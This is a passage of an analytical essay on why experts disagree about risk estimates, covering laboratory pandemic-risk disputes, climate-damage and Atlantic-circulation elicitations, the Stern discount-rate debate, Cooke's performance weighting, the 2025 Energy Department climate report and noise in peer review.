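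0.05 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 ≈ 5.9

but the true mean is about 50. The method misses most of the mean because it ignores everything above the 95th percentile.

Some of the errors made the risk look larger. The committee thought the Department had overestimated releases from earthquakes and tornadoes, perhaps by several orders of magnitude for earthquakes. Suppose the natural-hazard estimate was 20 times too high and the operational estimate 1,000 times too low. Correcting only the first would reduce the total from 0.11% to about 0.01%, while correcting both would raise it to about 5%. A reviewer who found only the earthquake error, which is easier to demonstrate, would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

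The committee had four months and hundreds of inputs to check, so it examined only a sample of the accident sequences. It concluded that the assessment was "technically inadequate in critical respects" and that operational risks were probably higher than the Department thought. Congress hadn't asked the committee for its own estimate and it didn't give one, so the public learned that 0.11% was probably too low, but not by how much.

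### What the verdict did and didn't settle

Like METR in its reviews of Anthropic, the National Research Council criticised the risk argument without finding fault with what it described. It warned readers not to infer that the building's design was inadequate, and said that the plans appeared sound. The Department's public summary emphasised this favourable part, reporting that the committee had affirmed the design and that the remaining questions were about assumptions used to capture uncertainty. It didn't mention that the committee considered the assessment an insufficient basis for judging the risks. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* also makes clear that formally judging the engineering was outside the committee's task, so its favourable comments were weaker support for the design than they seemed.

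Experience hasn't shown who was right. Three years after the laboratory's ribbon-cutting, an inspector general found that it still couldn't do all the work it was built for (Chilson, 2026, *Manhattan’s $1.25 billion animal disease research facility not fully operational, report says*). The Department had expected it to open in 2020.

Years of safe operation would do little to show which estimate is right. If the annual risk is 2.4%, the chance of ten years without a release is 79%. If it is one in 46,000, the chance is almost 100%. Ten years without a release would therefore shift the odds toward the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.3, and it would take about 96 such years to shift them by a factor of ten. A single release in the first year would shift them about 1,100-fold toward the higher estimate. Events may therefore not settle a dispute about a rare accident until one happens.

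### Two estimates for influenza research

In 2011 two research teams reported that they had made a strain of bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which react to influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one of the teams. Supporters thought such work would help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature and prevent a pandemic, but critics feared that a laboratory accident could cause one.

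Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated the danger in a 2014 article calling for a moratorium. Their calculation has two factors:

P(pandemic) = P(a worker is infected) × P(pandemic | a worker is infected)

To estimate the chance of a laboratory infection, they used US records of work with dangerous pathogens, which showed four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at the relevant level of containment, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. For the chance that an infection would start a pandemic, they used 5% to 60%, from models of how influenza spreads. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. They also used records from a US government institute, which suggested an infection rate of 1% per full-time worker per year and gave a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker per year. Because a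 pandemic could kill so many people, they calculated an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier disagreed with Lipsitch and Inglesby at every step. He replied in 2015 that these figures had little to do with his laboratory, where he expected an escape less than once in 33 billion years. That is an annual probability below about 3 in 100 billion, at least three million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

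| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Accident rate | The average for US laboratories working with dangerous pathogens | His laboratory has more safeguards, and none of the recorded infections involved a virus |
| Infection | Already included, because the records count infected workers | Protective equipment and vaccination make an exposure less likely to infect anyone |
| Onward spread | A 5% to 60% chance that one infection leads to a pandemic | Antiviral drugs and isolation would stop it, and spread between ferrets doesn't prove spread between people |

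Fouchier was right that the recorded infections involved bacteria and a fungus, but this objection explains very little of the gap. If the true rate of viral infections were 0.15% per laboratory-year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 2,044 years, so their absence can't rule out rates only slightly below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. A reading more generous to Fouchier treats the record as one infection in 2,044 years, a rate of 0.05%. That lowers the risk by a factor of four and leaves a gap of about 800,000-fold.

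Almost all of the gap must therefore come from how much Fouchier believed his safeguards reduced infection and onward spread. Six safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold would reduce it by a factor of a million, but only if each still worked that well after the others had failed. A worker who hides a mistake may also avoid isolation and miss the antiviral drugs, so one lapse can defeat several safeguards. The committee on the Kansas laboratory also objected to treating failures as independent, and it considered vanishingly small estimates out of line with most complex industrial systems.

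By Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, even someone who trusts Fouchier's reasoning about safeguards almost completely should put the risk far above his estimate. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that this reasoning is seriously wrong, and that in that case the annual risk is 0.01%, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure. The possibility of a mistake alone then adds one in 10 million to the annual risk, about 3,300 times Fouchier's estimate.

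Lipsitch and Inglesby's average may greatly overstate the danger at one unusually careful site, because it includes laboratories with weaker precautions and different pathogens. It is more useful for deciding whether to fund such research in general, since a funder can't assume that every laboratory will be as careful as the one in Rotterdam. Part of the disagreement was over whether to estimate the risk of a particular laboratory or of a kind of research.

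### Gryphon's assessment and the missing baseline

In October 2014, the US government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or enhanced abilities. The National Institutes of Health then hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of such research. Gryphon produced a draft in December 2015 and a final report of about 1,000 pages in 2016. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government, used the report in preparing its own recommendations.

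Gryphon mainly compared risks instead of estimating how likely a pandemic was, because it judged the data on human error in laboratories too poor to support absolute probabilities. It asked, for example, how much more dangerous an accident would be with a modified strain than with an existing one. Outside critics, including Lipsitch, objected that the government couldn't judge from a comparison whether the risk was acceptable. If a modification makes an accident ten times as dangerous, the annual risk might rise from one in a billion to one in 100 million, or from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Fouchier and his critics could have agreed on the ratio while their estimates of the absolute risk still differed by a factor of millions.

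The ratios were still useful for deciding which experiments deserved the most scrutiny. The advisory board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. This conclusion depends less on the baseline, because an error that affects every experiment equally doesn't change how they rank.

Sparse data also affects how modellers choose their inputs. *Supporting information event tree details and probabilities* (2024) documents a laboratory-accident model that appears to be Gryphon's. Where the modellers knew only the lowest and highest plausible failure rates, they treated every value in between as equally likely. Where they also knew a typical value, they used a triangular distribution that peaks there. If the highest rate was more than ten times the lowest, they worked on a logarithmic scale.

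The choice of scale can matter as much as a disputed study. Suppose a failure rate lies somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100. If every value on the ordinary scale is equally likely, the mean is about 0.5%. If every value on the logarithmic scale is equally likely, the mean is

(0.01 − 0.0001) / ln(0.01 / 0.0001) ≈ 0.2%

Two modellers with the same evidence would therefore differ by a factor of more than two on this input, and if five such inputs were multiplied together, they could differ by a factor of about 70. The logarithmic scale is reasonable when nobody knows the order of magnitude, but it always gives the lower mean.

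The same document cites the Department's 2012 assessment of the Kansas laboratory. The citation doesn't show how much the modellers relied on that assessment, but it is a reason to check whether two assessments share inputs before treating their agreement as confirmation. If both used the same optimistic failure rate, their results could agree closely and both be wrong.

### What panels of experts expected

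Estimates of deliberate attacks rest on even less accident data. For *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015), Crystal Boddie and colleagues surveyed about 60 specialists over several rounds, showing them one another's answers in between. The specialists estimated the chance that a biological attack would make more than 100 people ill within ten years. The average answer was a little under 60%, but individual answers varied so widely that the average did not reflect a shared view.

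No publicly known attack of that size followed. This is only weak evidence against the higher estimates. A specialist who estimated 57% gave the actual outcome a 43% chance, while one who estimated 5% gave it a 95% chance, so the outcome shifts the odds in favour of the more optimistic specialist by a factor of about 2.2. It would be rash to weight experts based on one such question.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked how AI affects the risk of human-caused epidemics, deliberate or accidental, that kill more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate of the current risk was 0.3% per year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. At constant rates,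 those figures imply risks of about 3% and 14% over ten years.

Most of the experts didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. Further testing with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that a model released in April 2025 had already reached it. This settled one premise, and an expert who stood by the original answers should have moved from the lower figure to the higher one, 1.5%. But someone who had imagined a 2030s system that could do far more than pass the test could reasonably revise the higher figure too. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

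The estimate of 1.5% also depends on whether good answers on a test help people do the practical work. Some specialists think written advice can replace much of the training that has kept biological weapons out of reach, while others think the main obstacle is skill that comes only with practice. Hong and colleagues tested part of this disagreement in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

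The result supports the specialists who stress practical skill, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. It should lower the estimates of anyone who expected those models to turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. But only about 5% of the AI group and 7% of the others completed the whole set, four or five people in each, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also didn't test trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked, and developers have since released much stronger models. An expert worried about a trained group using the AI of late 2026 would have little reason to change their estimate.

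## What has disagreement among climate experts revealed?

Most of the best-known studies of disagreement about climate change are not commissioned reviews. The studies of 1994, 2007 and 2019 discussed here were expert elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for their own estimates rather than their judgement of a report. The British government commissioned the Stern Review of 2006, but the most influential criticism from economists appeared in academic journals. The US Department of Energy commissioned reviews of its 2025 climate report from its own staff, and climate scientists then published a much longer review on their own initiative.

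### Economists and natural scientists on climate damage

In *Expert opinion on climate change*, Nordhaus (1994) asked 19 social and natural scientists how much global warming would harm the world economy. For 3°C of warming by 2090, their estimates ran from no loss to 21% of world output, with a median of 1.9% and a mean of 3.6%. The natural scientists' estimates were roughly 20 to 30 times those of the mainstream economists.

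The gap came from different views of what the warming would do, not from disagreement about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, because everyone was judging the same amount of warming. Economists know how farms and firms have adapted to past changes, while natural scientists know how ecosystems break down, and each group had to guess about the other's subject. The two groups may also have counted different things as damage, since the loss of a species barely affects measured output.

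When experts' opinions differ by discipline, the average depends on whom the researcher invites. Suppose every economist answers 1% and every natural scientist answers 20%. A panel of 15 economists and four natural scientists would have a mean of 5%, while a panel of four economists and 15 natural scientists would have a mean of 16%. Reporting the two groups separately is more informative.

Economists have become more worried since 1994, moving closer to the natural scientists' position. *Gauging economic consensus on climate change*, a survey of 738 economists who had published on the subject, found them increasingly alarmed, even compared with five years earlier. This is some evidence that the earlier economists were too relaxed, though the group of people who study climate economics has also changed.

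### How a discount rate divided Stern and his critics

Nicholas Stern's team estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, forever, and perhaps 20% or more, while avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1%. Stern therefore recommended large, immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus preferred to start modestly and tighten the policy over time.

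Most of the damage lies far in the future, so the recommendation depends heavily on the discount rate, the annual rate at which an analyst marks down future costs. Economists often calculate it as

r = δ + η × g

Here δ is the rate at which a cost is discounted merely because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer. Stern considered it wrong to value people less because they are born later. He set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the possibility of human extinction, a rate that implies a nearly 10% chance of extinction per century. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus used 1.5% for δ, 2 for η and growth of about 2%, which gives 5.5%.

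The table starts with Nordhaus's figures and replaces them with Stern's one at a time.

| Assumptions | Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All Nordhaus's | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |
| Stern's δ | 4.1% | $18 billion |
| Stern's δ and η | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| All Stern's | 1.4% | $249 billion |

One of the two men would value the same damage 53 times as highly as the other. On a log scale, their different values of δ, the discount rate on future welfare, account for about a third of this gap. Adding their different values of η, which sets how much less extra consumption is worth to richer people, brings the share to between two-thirds and five-sixths, depending on whether η or growth is changed first. The rest comes from the growth rate, the only one of the three inputs that is purely a forecast.

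Nordhaus also put Stern's δ and η into his own model of the climate and the economy, without changing its damage estimates. The best carbon tax for 2015 rose from $35 to about $360 per ton of carbon. The Stern Review had put the harm from a ton of carbon at a little over $300, so changing these two numbers was enough to explain the difference between the two estimates. The critics also disputed Stern's damage estimates, but this mattered much less.

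The choice of δ is mainly a question of value, like Carlsmith's premise that losing power would be a catastrophe, and no climate measurement will settle it. Nordhaus, however, thought the discount rate should match the returns people actually earn on investments, which would make it partly an empirical question. So the two men also disagreed about what kind of question they were answering.

Other critics accepted some parts of the Review and rejected others. Partha Dasgupta accepted a δ close to zero but thought an η of 1 showed too little concern for inequality between rich and poor generations. Martin Weitzman preferred a discount rate of about 6%, yet thought Stern might be right to want strong action, because of the small chance of catastrophic warming. Counting Weitzman simply as a critic would miss his partial support for the Review's conclusion. Stern's team responded to the criticism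 by publishing results for other values of δ and η, which lets readers apply their own.

### Could the Atlantic circulation collapse?

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. If it collapsed, parts of northern Europe would cool by several degrees. In *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2007), Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues asked 12 leading climate scientists how likely a collapse is, in interviews that usually lasted five to seven hours.

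The interviewers chose experts from across mainstream opinion, and when two declined, they invited others with similar backgrounds. Because experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, they asked for extreme values first and a best estimate last. They did not push for consensus, because an outlier might be right.

Eleven of the scientists estimated the probability that warming would cause a collapse, or irreversibly trigger one, by 2100. Three of them considered it impossible at any plausible level of warming.

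| Warming between 2000 and 2100 | Answers from the 11 scientists |
|---|---|
| 2°C | Four gave 5% or more |
| 4°C | Three gave 40% or more |
| 6°C | Six gave 10% or more, including four who gave 50% or more; the highest answer was 90%, from two scientists |

At 6°C, the scientists' answers ranged from 0% to 90%. Fixing the temperature removed any disagreement about future emissions or the climate's sensitivity to them, and the scientists had all accepted one definition of the circulation. The remaining disagreement was mostly about the ocean and how far to trust the models.

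Ten of the 12 experts rated the models very poor at predicting the loss of ice from glaciers and ice sheets. Several thought meltwater from Greenland could determine whether the circulation recovered or collapsed. One gave recovery and collapse equal chances, even though most models showed a recovery, because he thought the models represented the key processes badly. Experts who agreed about a model's output could therefore assign very different probabilities.

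Some of the spread came from the wording. Two scientists gave a low probability that the circulation would collapse by 2100, but a higher one that a collapse would happen or become irreversible by then. Those answers are compatible, since a collapse could become irreversible before 2100 and finish later. When Zickfeld and colleagues asked the two to clarify, one could not reconstruct his thinking and the other sent no corrections.

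Later research hasn't settled the matter. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated from sea-surface temperature records that it would collapse around the middle of the century, though other researchers doubted that such records could be used to predict when a collapse would happen.

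In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions. The Atlantic overturning circulation weakened in all of them but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Only one of the 12 scientists interviewed in 2004 had ranked that process as the most important driver of the circulation, and he was also one of the three who called a collapse impossible. Averaging the 12 answers would have hidden his reasoning, which now looks much stronger.

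That doesn't fully vindicate him. Also in 2025, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined model runs extending beyond 2100. In every run with high emissions, the deep northern part of the circulation eventually shut down, leaving a weak, shallow remnant. This may count as a collapse, depending on the definition, and as one triggered by 2100, depending on when it became irreversible. The scientists who answered 0% had ruled out both possibilities.

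### Weighting experts by test questions

Zickfeld's team had no way to tell which scientists were better at judging probabilities. Structured expert judgement is a formal method of collecting experts' estimates, and the mathematician Roger Cooke's version adds test questions with known answers. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used Cooke's version with 22 specialists at two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain.

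The specialists answered 16 test questions from their own field. For each quantity they gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, the values they thought the true answer had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If their probabilities are accurate, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the 95th percentile.

The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit this pattern. Write pᵢ for the expected share of answers in each of the four intervals, sᵢ for the actual share, and n for the number of questions. The analyst calculates

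2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and then finds the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score. Here are three invented experts who each answer 16 questions, with the true answers inside their ranges split evenly around the median.

| True answers below the range | Inside | Above | Calibration score |
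|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.001 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets no weight. Bamber's team set the cutoff at 0.01, and the third invented expert would fall below it. Among the real specialists, calibration scores spanned seven orders of magnitude while information scores varied only about threefold, so calibration largely determined the weights.

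Eight specialists passed, after Bamber and colleagues had excluded two others because one had misread the baseline and the other had understood the physical processes differently from the questionnaire. Otherwise, these two misunderstandings would have looked like disagreement about ice.

The weighted answers give the following sea-level rises by 2100, for warming measured from pre-industrial times. The totals also include the expansion of warmer seawater, melting glaciers and changes in water stored on land.

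| | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets, 2°C of warming | 26 cm | 3 to 81 cm |
| Ice sheets, 5°C of warming | 51 cm | 7 to 178 cm |
| Total sea-level rise, 2°C | 69 cm | 36 to 126 cm |
| Total sea-level rise, 5°C | 111 cm | 62 to 238 cm |

These ranges were wider than those from a similar exercise six years earlier. A wider spread can be a sign of progress. In those six years, glaciologists had learned a great deal and identified new ways for ice to collapse, but they could not say how fast the collapse would happen.

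Performance weights changed the estimates far less in the later exercise than in the earlier one. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, compared them with equal weights for 5°C of warming. Performance weights raised the median only from 46 cm to 48 cm and lowered the 95th percentile from 1.73 m to 1.48 m. In the earlier exercise, the mean contribution from the ice sheets at 3°C of warming was about 62 cm with equal weights and 34 cm with performance weights, which relied on only two of the experts.

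Those comparisons treat the melting, snowfall and flow of ice as independent. Kurowicka and colleagues also used the specialists' answers about whether an extreme in one process makes an extreme in another more likely. With those answers included, the chance that ice sheets alone would add more than 2 m rose from 1% to 4.8%. For anyone planning for the worst case, dependence between the processes mattered more than the choice of weights.

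The weights did not resolve the disagreement among the best performers. Two specialists together received more than half of the total weight, but one expected an average rise of 79 cm from the ice sheets and the other expected 43 cm, so experts can be well calibrated and still disagree about Antarctica.

### Do performance weights work?

The basic case for performance weights is that experts differ widely in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 panels and found that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst's. This ratio exaggerates the gap between experts because the score magnifies differences. In the invented example, raising the number of misses from two to eight out of 16 lowered the score about a thousandfold. Still, an expert whose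 ranges miss half the time, when they should miss a tenth of the time, is badly overconfident.

A fair test must use questions that played no part in setting the weights. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) split the test questions from each of 13 studies in half, set the weights on one half and scored them on the other, then swapped the halves. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 trials. Cooke put the probability of this at 0.0012 if the two methods were equally good, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is 0.0047, and even that assumes the two trials from each study are independent.

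Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, was more sceptical. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, but if the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, also left out one question at a time. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng found no significant difference between the two kinds of weights across 40 studies, although Lin and Cheng's analysis of 28 studies a year earlier had favoured performance weights.

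Cooke objected that this test is biased against his method. Removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly, and the test then uses that same question to judge the result. The objection is sound, and the bias is worst when there are few questions.

For the 33 newer panels, Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 panels on the product of calibration and information. They did so because their information score was about twice as high, though their calibration was only about three-quarters as good. Someone choosing the most likely height for a sea wall might accept that trade, but someone reporting on a rare catastrophe should be more reluctant, because a range that is too narrow can leave the catastrophe out.

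Much of the benefit may come from asking for ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared ways of predicting a single value, using 530 experts and 580 test questions. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median was 46% better than combining their medians. With performance weights, the improvement was 65%. An author who has no test questions can still get most of that gain by asking each reviewer for a range.

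Cooke invented the method and helped write much of the research supporting it, so the independent tests deserve particular attention. Their results are mixed. All these tests score experts on further questions with known answers, and nobody can yet check whether skill at estimating recent changes in glaciers carries over to predicting the state of Antarctica in 2100.

### The Department of Energy's 2025 climate report

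In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer to write a review of climate science. All five were well known for disputing mainstream assessments. They accepted that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but concluded that the warming would probably do less economic damage than people commonly believe and that aggressive efforts to prevent it might do more harm than good.

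The Department published the report in July. On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in proposing to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding is the legal basis for many US climate rules.

The commissioned reviewers, who read a draft, were researchers and policy experts from the Department's own Office of Science and national laboratories. The Department didn't publish their comments with the report, so readers couldn't see what the reviewers had objected to or how the authors had replied. OMB's rules on peer review call for publishing both the comments and the replies for the most influential government assessments.

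The Department then invited public comments. Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, who also co-wrote the ice-sheet study, organised a response of over 400 pages from more than 85 climate experts. They found the report biased, full of errors and unfit to inform policy, and objected repeatedly to selective use of evidence. Zeke Hausfather, a scientist whose work the report cited, complained that it had used a single figure from the supplement to his 2019 paper to cast doubt on climate models, when the paper had found that past models predicted warming well.

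The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published their own assessment in September. The assessment, which they funded themselves, covered the evidence since 2009 rather than the Department's report. They concluded that the endangerment finding had been accurate, that the evidence for it had since become stronger, and that the harm from human-caused greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

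Two advocacy organizations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had sued in August under a law that requires federal advisory committees to have balanced membership and to meet in public. Wright dissolved the group in September, and its members said they would continue their work independently. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the Department had broken the law in setting up and running the group. The Environmental Protection Agency repealed the endangerment finding the following month, mainly on legal grounds, and did not rely on the report.

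### Uncertainty or selection?

The five authors' agreement with one another provides almost no evidence about the climate. If one climate researcher in 20 shared their general outlook, five chosen at random would all share it about once in three million draws. Wright's choice of people whose views were already public explains their agreement much better than chance does.

The 85 critics were also self-selected. Many already considered the report poor when they volunteered to respond, and scientists who thought it was sound had little reason to join. So the ratio of 85 critics to five authors doesn't measure opinion in the field. The critics' case rests on specific objections that readers can check, such as the claim that the report represented Hausfather's paper unfairly. The National Academies' conclusion adds weight to their case because its committee had a broader task and a formal process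 for choosing members, although the committee could have shared some of the critics' assumptions.

Selection does not explain everything, because the authors were often writing about uncertain quantities. One is climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put it between 2°C and 5°C with at least 90% probability, and the five authors favoured evidence for values near the bottom of that range. A low value is possible, but their choice of studies made it look more likely than the full evidence does.

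Zickfeld's 12 scientists disagreed even more widely, putting the probability of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation anywhere from 0% to 90%. But the researchers had chosen them to represent the mainstream of the field, so their range is much better evidence of real uncertainty than the gap between the Department's authors and their critics. Before treating a similar gap as uncertainty, an author could ask a few mainstream scientists for their estimates. If nearly all of them fall close to one side, the gap mostly reflects who wrote the report.

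## How much of the spread is noise, and how much depends on who was asked?

Two equally expert reviewers with the same evidence may still give different probabilities because one is gloomier about everything or filled in the form on a bad day. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such unwanted variation "noise". Some of the spread among Carlsmith's reviewers is probably noise, and some depends on whom Open Philanthropy asked.

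### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Level noise is the tendency of some judges to give higher or lower answers than others across the board. Pattern noise is the variation left over, as when a judge is unusually harsh on one kind of case. Occasion noise comes from passing influences such as mood or fatigue. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's formula, which counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise:

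system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In a risk report, the premises can take the place of cases. Suppose Ines and Karl review a new version of the report on the soil microbe, and Karl answers again a month later.

| | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Product estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 80% | 20% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Karl | 20% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Karl, a month later | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |

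In the first round, Ines's answers on the three premises are 4, 1 and 16 times Karl's. Averaged on a log scale, the ratio is 4, which is their difference in level. The departures from 4 on the second and third premises are pattern noise. They cancel when each reviewer multiplies their answers together, so Ines's product is 64 times Karl's, the same as if each of her answers had been 4 times his.

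A month later the ratios are 4, 2 and 8. On a log scale, Karl's total hasn't changed, but half of the apparent pattern has gone. One round of reviews can separate level from pattern, but it can't show how much of either would recur in a second round. If Karl had been in a bad mood and lowered all three answers, the author would have mistaken that for a lasting difference in level.

To measure occasion noise, an author has to ask a reviewer the same question again, preferably after the reviewer has forgotten the first answer. Half the squared difference between the logs of the two answers estimates the occasion variance. If the second answer is double the first, the base-ten logs differ by 0.30, and the estimate is 0.30² / 2 = 0.045. One pair gives a very rough estimate, but an author can average the estimates over several premises and reviewers.

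### Noise among Carlsmith's reviewers

Among the eight of Carlsmith's reviewers who supplied the divergence shares, the variance on a typical premise is about 0.046 in base-ten logarithms. Level noise accounts for 0.0097 of this, or 21%, after correcting for the differences in reviewers' averages that pattern noise creates by chance. Pattern noise, including any occasion noise, accounts for the other 0.0363.

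Multiplying changes the proportions. A pessimistic reviewer's level raises all six answers, so its effect on the log total is six times as large and its variance is 36 times as large. Pattern noise partly cancels, and its variance is only six times as large:

variance of the log total = 36 × 0.0097 + 6 × 0.0363 ≈ 0.35 + 0.22 = 0.57

Level noise therefore accounts for about 62% of the spread in product estimates, although it accounts for only a fifth of the variation in single answers. Leaving out one reviewer at a time gives figures from 49% to 84%, so the exact share is uncertain. A report with more premises would magnify differences in level further. If a reviewer gives low estimates for every premise, an author should ask about that general outlook before arguing over each premise.

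Some of this "noise" may reflect real knowledge. The calculation can't distinguish a reviewer who is merely optimistic from one who knows something relevant to every premise, such as how far ahead of human institutions AI systems are likely to be.

The published reviews give each person's answers only once, so nobody can calculate their occasion noise. Carlsmith says his own estimate moves between about 1% and 10%, which gives a rough idea of how large that noise could be. If that range covers two-thirds of the estimates he would give on different occasions, its standard deviation is half a log unit and its variance is 0.25, equal to 44% of the variance among the eight reviewers. If it covers 95% of them, the share is 11%. Kahneman and his co-authors tentatively think occasion noise is usually a small part of the total, but they had more routine judgements in mind.

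### How often do reviewers of the same document agree?

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

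The second experiment covered 882 papers in 2021, and the reviewers didn't know about it. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement. Again, the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Many were borderline, and the disagreement falls to 16% if two decisions count as agreeing when a committee had marked its decision as close and a small change would have made them match.

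On 24 of the 2021 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, though each was unanimous. An author who had received only one set of reviews would have seen no disagreement and had no reason to suspect that a few other reviewers might say the opposite.

Cortes and Lawrence also divided the variation in scores into its sources. Differences between papers contributed 1.28, differences in reviewers' general strictness 0.24, and reviewers' particular opinions of each paper 1.27. Level noise was thus 16% of the variation that came from reviewers, close to the 21% for single answers among Carlsmith's eight reviewers. The reviewers' opinions had some value, since rejected papers with higher scores later attracted more citations, but among accepted papers Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between scores and citations.

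Reviewers of grant applications have sometimes agreed even less. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about quality, in either the scores or the written critiques.

That result comes from 25 applications that had all won funding, so their quality varied less than in a normal pool. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows that leaving out weak applications can reduce measured agreement to zero even when reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the documents, so it falls when the documents are alike. Erosheva and colleagues found reliabilities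 above 0.6 for complete sets of applications from two organisations.

Averaging more reviewers also helps. If one review has reliability r, the average of n independent reviews has reliability

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analysed 412 scientists' reviews of 48 grant applications. They estimated a reliability of 0.2 for three reviewers, which implies about 0.08 for one. By the formula, eight reviewers would reach 0.4 and 12 would reach 0.5. All the applications were eventually funded, half of them only after revision, so these figures may also underestimate reliability for a full pool of applications.

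Larger collections of data show somewhat more agreement between reviewers, but it is still low. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average reliability of 0.34. On another measure, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the average was 0.17. Studies with more manuscripts tended to find less agreement, so small studies may overstate it.

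*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. Removing every reviewer's general leniency or strictness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, so training harsh reviewers to be kinder would do little to reduce it. Reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than the others. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more issues on which informed people differ, which would make some of the extra disagreement useful.

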